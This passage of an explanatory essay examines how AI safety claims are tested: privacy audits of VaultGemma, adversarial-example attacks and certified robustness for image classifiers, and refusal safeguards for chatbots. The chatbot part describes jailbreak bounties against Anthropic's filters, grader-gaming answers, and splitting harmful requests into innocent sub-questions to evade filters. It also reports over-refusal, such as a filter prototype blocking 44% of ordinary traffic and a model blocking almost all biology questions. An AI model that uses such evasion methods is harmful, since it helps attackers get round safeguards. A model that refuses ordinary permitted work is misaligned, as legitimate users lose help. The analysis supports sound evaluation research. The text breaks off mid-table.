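The cause was a mistake in the code, which underestimated each example's influence by a factor of 4,096, the batch size, and so added only 1/4,096 of the noise required. The designers accepted the result and began correcting the noise, though the correction makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues had trained far more models than they needed. They calculated that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

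If the attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible record and the auditors had tried only a few.

### What auditors can do now

Training 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one training run. An auditor writes, say, 1,000 distinctive records, known as canaries, and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included. If ε is 2 as claimed, and ignoring δ, even the best guesser should be right at most about 88% of the time, so 950 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute the claim.

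These audits catch large errors well but often miss small ones. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies their limits, after earlier experiments suggested that for some algorithms the measured value stays below the true one however much evidence the auditor collects. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), which audited image classifiers, the measured lower bounds on ε were close to zero when the claimed ε was 1. When the claimed ε was 10, specially designed canaries gave a lower bound of only about 1. Such an audit could easily miss a bug that doubled or tripled ε.

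Researchers are still improving the method. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets better results by tracking the canaries' effects throughout training, which requires access to the training run. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tests different kinds of canary, including a pair of tokens that appears together nowhere else in the data.

Auditors can also inspect the code directly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software twice on datasets that differed in one record, with the same random numbers each time, and looked for differences that should not have been there. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One library could set the noise to zero under certain settings, and another performed two operations that each used up ε but counted only one of them. They found no violation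 in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise, though this doesn't prove it has no bugs.

Outsiders can't do much of this with VaultGemma. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and the same weights could have come from a run with or without it. Google published the weights and described the method, but its report contains no canary audit of ε. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to trust that Google trained the model as it described.

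### What NIST tells evaluators to check

NIST has no standard for differential privacy, but it has published guidance, Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the 2023 draft. The draft recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. Joseph Near and David Darais knew from experience how easily an implementation can go wrong, because they had helped to design the method that Tramèr and colleagues refuted.

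The guidance arranges the things to check in a pyramid, where each layer depends on the ones below it. The table lists the layers from top to bottom, with examples based mostly on the draft.

| What to check | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| ε | it is so large that the guarantee means little |
| Unit of privacy | it protects one taxi trip but not the passenger's home address |
| Algorithms, usefulness and bias | the code adds too little noise, or the noise swamps the figures for small groups |
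| Side channels, security and access control | a query takes longer if Joe's record is present, or a hacker steals the original data |
| Query model and threat model | analysts keep asking new questions, or the organisation holding the data is dishonest |
| Data collection | sensitive data leaks before anyone adds noise |

Near and Darais called the draft a first step towards standards. They wrote that a real standard should prescribe settings or solutions for all of these hazards, and laboratories could then certify systems against it. Certification would be especially useful here because few buyers can judge the mathematics themselves. When NIST released the final version, Gary Howarth, one of its authors, said there was still "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

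### How large ε should be

In cryptography, an attacker's advantage should be negligible. ε = 2 falls far short of that standard, since an attacker guessing whether a record was in the data could be right 88% of the time. But a useful model can't meet the standard. If ε were far smaller than one divided by the number of records, a developer could replace the entire dataset, one record at a time, and still get almost the same model, which means the model would have learned almost nothing from its data. Developers therefore have to accept some leakage, and the definition doesn't specify how much.

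The NIST draft describes ε ≤ 1 as conservative and reports that many organisations use values between 1 and 20. At ε = 20, the formal guarantee allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of up to 485 million. Real leaks are often much smaller than the guarantee allows, and the draft says large values may still give meaningful protection in some cases, but the proof no longer guarantees that protection.

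Dwork and two colleagues proposed in 2019 that organisations publish their choices in a shared registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with over 30 entries and a plan for NIST to host it. As of March 2026 the group was still revising the plan, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. A registry would show people what is normal, but it might also make a bad choice look acceptable because others had made it. Altman and colleagues note that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks.

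### Whose data counts as one record

The draft argues that the unit of privacy often matters more than ε. In its example, a café sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but an attacker may still learn that they bought hundreds. Hiding the hundreds of purchases as well means making the unit everything one customer bought, which requires more noise.

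VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of text, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repeated sequence separately. For someone whose personal page appeared seven times, the values of ε add up to 14. In theory, an attacker's odds could then rise by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is enough to go from 1% sure to almost certain that the page was in the data. This is the worst case for repeated sampling, since Google sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. But a person may also appear on many different pages.

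Sinha and McKenna (2025) agree in *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, that protecting each user would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom, but developers usually don't know this for web text. If Anna writes an email about Ben's illness, it isn't clear whether the email is her data or his. NIST warns in its draft that defining a unit for text, photos or video can be "difficult or impossible".

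The guarantee also depends on how "differ" is defined. Two datasets may differ because one has an extra record, or because one record has replaced another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can leak up to twice as much. *Beyond Membership* (2025) used attacks that tried to tell which of two records the developer had used, and measured leaks larger than the ε calculated for adding or removing a record. That ε was correct for adding or removing a record, but the attacks tested replacement.

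### Facts that appear in many records

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from one record, so it does little to hide a fact that appears in many. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. The model is useful only because it can learn such repeated facts. The limit on learning from single records probably explains some of its low TriviaQA score, since a piece of trivia may appear in only a few places. Some researchers argue more generally that keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness.

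The number of times a fact appears in the data is a poor guide to whether it is private. The name of a capital city and a stolen home address might each appear on 500 web pages, and differential privacy treats them alike. It also permits conclusions about people who aren't in the data. A model can learn that most people with a certain job have a certain illness, because leaving out any one person's record would make almost no difference to that finding. An employer can then apply the finding to a new applicant.

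Google filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's training data. That could help with the stolen address, but somebody still had to decide what counts as personal, and the ε of 2 does not measure how well the filter worked.

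## Robustness of image classifiers to small changes in the input

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record. Researchers have tried to prove a similar limit for finished models, that a model's answer stays the same when someone slightly alters the input. They have mostly studied image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 two groups independently showed that an attacker can usually make a classifier return a different label by changing a picture's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

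### An exact definition

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of the field, give the usual definition. A classifier f is robust at a picture x within distance r if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most r.

Two measures of distance are common. The first is the largest change to any single colour value. A typical limit is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The second is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under a limit of 1, an attacker can change one value by all 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

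A robustness claim of this kind meets the first four conditions. It covers one network with fixed weights, which accepts pictures of one size and returns one of, say, ten labels. Anyone can check a violation by measuring the distance between two pictures and running the classifier on both. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and may change the picture within the limit but can't change the classifier. Researchers measure the claim's strength by r, which they usually report together with robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and robustly within r.

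If a classifier is robust to changes of size up to r, no change that small will alter its label, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't find one. Bits of security, by contrast, measure the effort an attack takes. A robust label can still be wrong. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog can be provably robust, and it then makes the same mistake on every picture within r of the original. Robust accuracy therefore counts a picture only if its label is both correct and robust.

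### How published defences failed

The standard attack resembles training, except that the attacker changes the pixels instead of the model's parameters. Software calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, trims anything over the limit, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

Many early defences worked only by making this calculation fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed, without a formal proof, that these defences would resist attackers who knew the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation. For example, a defence might first clean up the picture with an operation that gives the attack software no useful direction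 in which to change it. The software then gets stuck even though adversarial examples still exist.

Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the pixel changes as if that step had left the picture unchanged. This approximation was good enough because a cleaned picture is close to the original. With this and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the limits each designer had set. They also listed warning signs of a bad test. For example, an attack that may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty.

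Designers then began to test their work with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for one particular defence. About a third of new defences had such a test in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single attack would have worked against all 13. A conformance test built on a fixed set of attacks will therefore miss weaknesses that a skilled person would find.

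These attacks were about as effective at refuting designers' claims as the one on HAWK. The designers had made precise claims and shared their code. In 12 of the 13 cases they acknowledged that the attack was effective, and in the other they didn't reply. But some cryptographic designs, such as AES, have withstood cryptanalysis, and no comparable design has emerged for image classifiers.

The method that has lasted best is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In 2018, the best version that Athalye and colleagues tested kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, with a limit of about 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public ranking of 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all tested at this limit with the same four attacks.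 The record of about 74% dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that model first.

Training that model took 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10^21 operations. According to Brau and colleagues, its designers estimated that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching it would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many. Even the 74% could fall if someone found a better attack, and an encryption scheme that failed on a quarter of all messages would be useless.

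### Proving a radius by voting over noisy copies

An attack can show that a classifier isn't robust, but a failed attack can't show that it is. Proving robustness directly is extremely slow for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by proving something about a vote. Their method works as follows:

1. Software makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise of strength σ to each.
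2. An ordinary classifier labels every copy.
3. The label with the most votes becomes the answer.
4. The software uses the vote shares to calculate a radius R within which no change to the picture can alter the answer.

The formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who changes 1,000 pixels by five steps each therefore can't change the answer.

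The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the original picture. When the attacker alters the picture, the whole cloud moves. We know only that the classifier labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". Of all the classifiers that do so, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28σ (here 0.64) from the cloud's centre. For that classifier, a shift of 0.3 towards the boundary reduces the "cat" share to 75%. A shift of 0.64 puts the cloud's centre on the boundary, which reduces the share to 50% and ends the majority.

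The argument works for any classifier, however large, and needs no hardness assumption. An earlier version, PixelDP, used the mathematics of differential privacy to show that a small change to a picture barely changes the probability of each label. Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius and showed that it is the largest these probabilities alone can guarantee.

In practice the software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat". We can then be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and, even if the classifier labels them all "cat", increases the radius only to 1.91.

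Stronger noise allows guarantees over larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, one of the 2019 classifiers labelled 67% of images correctly without an attack and provably labelled 49% correctly under any change within a distance of 0.5. Another, with four times as much noise, labelled 44% correctly without an attack and provably labelled 12% correctly under any change within a distance of 3.

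### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The main alternative is to build a network with a limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If "cat" leads every other label by enough, no small change to the picture can close the gap. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same picture. In an ordinary network, the correct label led by 10.2 points, but that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. In a network with a Lipschitz bound, the answer was guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24. Computing this guarantee takes a single run of the network and no sampling.

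*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces the largest networks of this kind so far. The table compares them with BRONet, a leading design from 2025, and with the original smoothing method.

| Pictures | Method | Distance | Correct without attack | Provably correct within the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
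| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

The 81.7% for CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with the 74% record for adversarial training, because the two figures were measured under different limits on how much a picture can change. Changing every colour value by 8/255, the limit for the 74% figure, is a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 on these pictures, roughly 12 times the 0.14 in the table.

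Progress on ImageNet has been slow. LipNeXt beat BRONet by only half a percentage point at a distance of 0.14, though without the generated training images that BRONet used. At a distance of 1, smoothing from 2019 still has the higher certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed.

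The software that issues certificates can contain bugs too. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in one such program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on nearly all of them. The error was in the program, not the theorem, as with the privacy method whose code added too little noise.

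### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 standardises

An international standard published in August 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already covers this kind of proof (ISO/IEC, 2023). It sets out a methodology for assessing neural networks with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The developer describes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement precisely and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. In one of the standard's examples, a picture of a car must keep its label when rotated by up to five degrees.

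Two rules make a robustness claim precise enough to refute. The developer must specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability they expect. Anyone who uses the results to compare two networks must make sure that both perform the same task and that the proofs cover the same inputs and objective.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 lets the developer choose how much change the network should withstand, as if the ML-KEM standard had defined the attacker's game but let each vendor choose the number of bits. A supplier could prove, and accurately report, that the network's label for an image stays the same when one pixel changes by one step, without having shown anything useful. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is therefore closer to a process standard than to an outcome standard.

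### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most work on defences had little to do with real security. They found that more than 50 papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. A common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this person could knock the sign over instead, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

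Gilmer and colleagues also consider illegal streaming and spam. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, so there is no original to measure changes against. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling case.

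Distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change. A certificate can therefore be correct while the car still drives through the junction, so the definition often fails the sixth condition. Certified classifiers also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. LipNeXt labels at most 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78% for the ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. A carmaker might well lose more safety from those mistakes than it gains from the certificate.

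The objection is weaker now than in 2018, because people have started to ask AI models what a picture shows. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested slightly altered pictures on commercial models. When someone asks a chatbot to check an altered news photograph, the model responds to something the attacker chose, and the attack works on the user because the change is invisible. The researchers used techniques known for about a decade to try to make models misidentify people or overlook sexual content. Over hundreds of attempts, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

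*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also sets out a more general reply to Gilmer and colleagues. Resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness, even if it isn't sufficient, since an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one. A fixed limit on the size of the change also lets researchers compare defences and see whether they are improving. This is a good argument for the research, and RobustBench is evidence for it. It is a much weaker argument for certifying products, because an attacker can use whatever method is easiest, including changes larger than the limit.

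### Why language models are harder

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have moved from this problem, which they still haven't solved, to problems with language models that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to an original image because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label. But developers want a language model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so an attacker who tries to get around its refusals has no original text to stay close to. People can also disagree about whether the resulting answer is harmful.

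Researchers can still set a limit on how much a text may change. Brau and colleagues cite a method that proves a text classifier's answer will stay the same under a certain number of edits. This could be useful for a spam filter, but it wouldn't stop someone from writing a completely new request. Brau and colleagues also know of no one who has certified a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, at distances comparable to those for older image networks.

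Machine unlearning shows how a precise problem can become vague. It originally meant removing one record's influence, leaving a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the record. Researchers could test this by training a second model without that record. Developers of language models may instead want to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping ordinary biology. Nobody can list the records that contain exactly this knowledge, and training a second large model for comparison costs too much.

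Robustness is also harder to evaluate in language models than in image classifiers. Researchers can count an image classifier's wrong labels, but they often use a second language model to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same attacks as the judge. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same version.

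Some researchers reply that the new problems are harder because they are real, and that the old limits were artificial. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real danger can be valuable without an exact definition of harm. For scientific progress, though, they recommend small, formal problems like the one for images, and doubt that anyone who fails at those will succeed at the broader ones. Even an exact definition may not lead to a solution. More than ten years after researchers discovered adversarial examples, the best classifier on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures.

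## Refusing harmful requests

Chatbot developers want their models to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. This aim is much vaguer than labelling pictures correctly. A standards body that wrote "the model must not help with serious harm" would have to define harm and say how serious it must be. It would also have to decide whether an answer counts as help if the person could have found the same information in a library, and whether testers should judge answers one at a time or together.

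The rule should also distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) do in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user causes an accident, while a criminal who tricks it into writing malicious software misuses it. Testers can look for accidents by asking ordinary questions. To test for misuse, they need people who try hard to get around the refusals and a way to tell when those people succeed.

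### The same question from two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can crush a certain sleeping tablet and stir it into yoghurt. A correct answer would help a nurse whose patient can't swallow tablets, but it would also help someone who wants to drug a housemate.

If two users ask the same question, one for a harmful purpose and one for a harmless one, a rule based only on the text must treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The chatbot could ask why the person wants to know, but anyone can claim to be a nurse. Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center included this problem in a 2026 benchmark of 27 models by writing three versions of each question. One stated a harmful purpose, one stated no purpose, and one claimed a benign purpose such as research. A standard could require refusal whenever the user states a harmful purpose. Testers could check that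 easily, but it would stop only the users who disclose their harmful purpose.

A useful standard for refusals would need an estimate of who asks each question and how much damage they could do. If one in 10,000 people who ask about a tablet wants to drug somebody, refusing denies 9,999 people an answer to withhold information that is probably printed on the leaflet. If the question were about a weapon that could kill thousands, the same ratio might justify refusing. ML-KEM's security game needs no such estimates, because an attacker who can recognise the key wins whatever their motive.

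### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nearly all misuse depends on context the model does not have. Their main example is the phishing email, which lures someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as an ordinary work email would. The harmful part is the file, which the model is not given. Preventing a model from writing phishing emails would therefore require preventing it from writing emails at all.

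Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context, which an attacker can leave out. The model then lacks the information it needs to decide correctly, however intelligent it is. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in software that scans incoming email. They also think developers can detect misuse more easily afterwards, because an account's hundreds of requests reveal more than any single one.

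Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their claim that AI safety is not a model property. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should always refuse to produce it. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject consented. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Since both sides accept that some measures belong in the model, they mostly disagree about how many do.

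Biological weapons are a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because few people have an innocent reason to ask a public chatbot how to build one. They thought the argument applied even there. They wrote that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work, where most questions concern ordinary biology. A model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist.

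The first of these points is weaker now. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's own tests found the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", including capabilities they could not find anywhere else. But the point about ordinary biology has held up well. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a cautious developer would have to. To reduce the disruption, it passed blocked questions to an older, less capable model, so that a biology student still got an answer.

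### Harmful tasks split into innocent questions

An attacker can also avoid asking anything that looks harmful. Someone who wants to cheat pensioners could ask which online services older people use, how banks word their security notices, and why people act quickly when a message mentions a deadline. A charity that teaches pensioners to avoid fraud might ask the same questions. Testing each answer separately would reveal nothing wrong, even if the three together amount to a plan.

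Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what the attacker has learned by the end. Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a harmful question a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

An attacker who goes from 25% to 90% sure of the right answer has gained about 1.15, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by p₁ stops the measure from exaggerating small gains. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is the same ninefold increase as going from 10% to 90%, but its score is only a hundredth as large because the attacker still knows almost nothing.

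Glukhov and colleagues tested whether splitting up a harmful request gets it past a model's safeguards, using multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small model with little knowledge of its own broke each question into harmless-looking parts, put them to a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs, and combined the answers. In biology, the average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. The filters also flagged the split questions less often, about 0.34 times per attack against 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, leakage with the same small model was 0.48 against 0.32, a gap that could easily be chance.

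A developer could promise to keep the expected leakage below a limit ε, whatever the attacker already knows and whichever k questions they ask. This promise resembles differential privacy, and the limits add up similarly. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on each other.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a limit on how much harmful information a model leaks makes the model less useful. Their simplest defence returns the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. If the worst possible question would leak 1 and the limit is 0.1, then t is 10%, so nine out of ten answers are blank. If the attacker may ask ten questions and the limit applies to the total, t falls to 1%, even in the favourable case where combining the answers leaks nothing extra. Harmless users whose questions go through this defence get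 the same proportion of blanks.

More sophisticated defences can do better, but they are also limited. A harmless user can learn at most ε plus a second term, which is large only if the user's interests differ from the attacker's or the answers steer the attacker towards harmless conclusions. A vaccine researcher would therefore lose much more information than someone asking about tax law.

The measure deals well with split questions and expresses the promise as a number. But someone first has to list the harmful questions and decide which answers to each are harmful. The multiple-choice test came with such a list, but ordinary conversation doesn't. The limit on k is also hard to enforce, because an attacker can open a second account or put half the questions to another company's model.

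### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Even with a perfect definition of harm, developers would still have to enforce it. Many use filters, separate programs that read the user's prompt or the model's answer and block anything dangerous. A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can make the filter fail. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author, gave encryption its first rigorous definition with Micali, and the theorem has a similar form.

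The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without computing for a set length of time. It also assumes a source of harmless prompts varied enough not to keep producing the same few. Under these assumptions, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that make it produce harmful answers. No filter can tell these prompts from the harmless ones if it runs significantly faster than the model.

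A second theorem covers filters that read answers. For any language model, there is another model of similar speed, and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with outside filters alone and need access to its internal workings.

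The theorems show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the ones in their proof may behave in contrived ways. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but the result only rules out certifying a low-compute filter as safe for every possible model. Showing that a particular filter fails on a particular model requires testing.

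### Anthropic's refusal game

Anthropic has tested its filters with something close to a cryptographer's game. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters, which were trained using a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals. The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

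| | ML-KEM's security game | Anthropic's ten-question bounty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | ML-KEM with fixed parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fixed filters |
| What the attacker may do | submit any ciphertext except one | write any prompt |
| How the attacker wins | recognises the real key more often than chance | gets detailed answers to ten set questions with one jailbreak |
| Who decides | anyone who knows how the coin fell | a language model with a scoring sheet |
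| Measure of strength | computing operations | hours of human effort |

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to look for one. About 183 took an active part over two months, spending more than 3,000 hours in total (Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail given by a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes.

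One report that had seemed to win actually exploited a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filters. The mistake let through up to 128 more tokens after a filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filters. That is reasonable for a claim about the filters themselves, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A model that refused everything would win this game easily, so the claim means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests. Anthropic then built an improved version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unfiltered model, and invited the public to attack a demonstration for a week.

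Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the participant had fed the model parts of one answer and had to adapt the prompt for other questions. Anthropic's staff had to judge which of the four results counted as universal jailbreaks, whereas a forged HAWK signature can be confirmed without interpretation.

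The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the rule that a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions to win. He would have counted one that worked on only some of them as evidence of a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues required all ten because an amateur following a complex process needs help at nearly every step. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. But an expert stuck on only two steps would need only those two answers, so Willison's objection is stronger for attackers who already know a lot.

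### How graders decide that an answer is harmful

To grade a participant's answer, Anthropic's software first collected answers to the same question from models without safeguards. A language model turned these into a list of the facts that a detailed answer should contain. Another model then scored the participant's answer against this list. In the bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the answers from models without safeguards.

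The choice of one half made a large difference. By that measure, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report answered more than five. In their automated tests, an answer instead had to cover at least a quarter of the expected topics and at least two harmful ones, and another model had to confirm that the answer addressed the question.

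The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring rather than getting past the filters. Some reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless but the answer still contained facts on the grading sheet. Others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points through length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

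Rewording also distorts the success rates. When the researchers gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% of the answers counted as harmful. The figure was 14% for a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% for one with both kinds of filter. Most of these prompts would have failed without any safeguards, so the 0.5% figure does not mean that the safeguards stopped 99.5% of dangerous answers.

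In the demonstration, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all results would have changed if it had run the grader again. That rate is low, but it only compares two runs of the same grader, and a chemist might disagree with both much more often. The sheet does at least test for particular facts, so it avoids the fault that Rando and colleagues found in judges that count anything except a refusal as harmful.

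An incorrect answer can also get a high score, because the scoring sheet is based on what unguarded models wrote. If those models all made the same mistake, an answer that repeats it earns points. Checking the answer directly would mean following its instructions to see whether they produce a weapon, which nobody can responsibly do.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests both whether models resist misuse and whether they still help harmless users, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The Combating Terrorism Center asked each question only once, without using a jailbreak or retrying after a refusal, and therefore describes its figures as lower bounds.

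### Later bounties

Anthropic has since repeated the game with new filters and eight questions. The table shows results from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts a weakness as serious if, on more than five questions, one attack gets at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and as universal if it does so on all eight.

| Filters | Attackers' prompts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
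| --- | --- | --- | --- |
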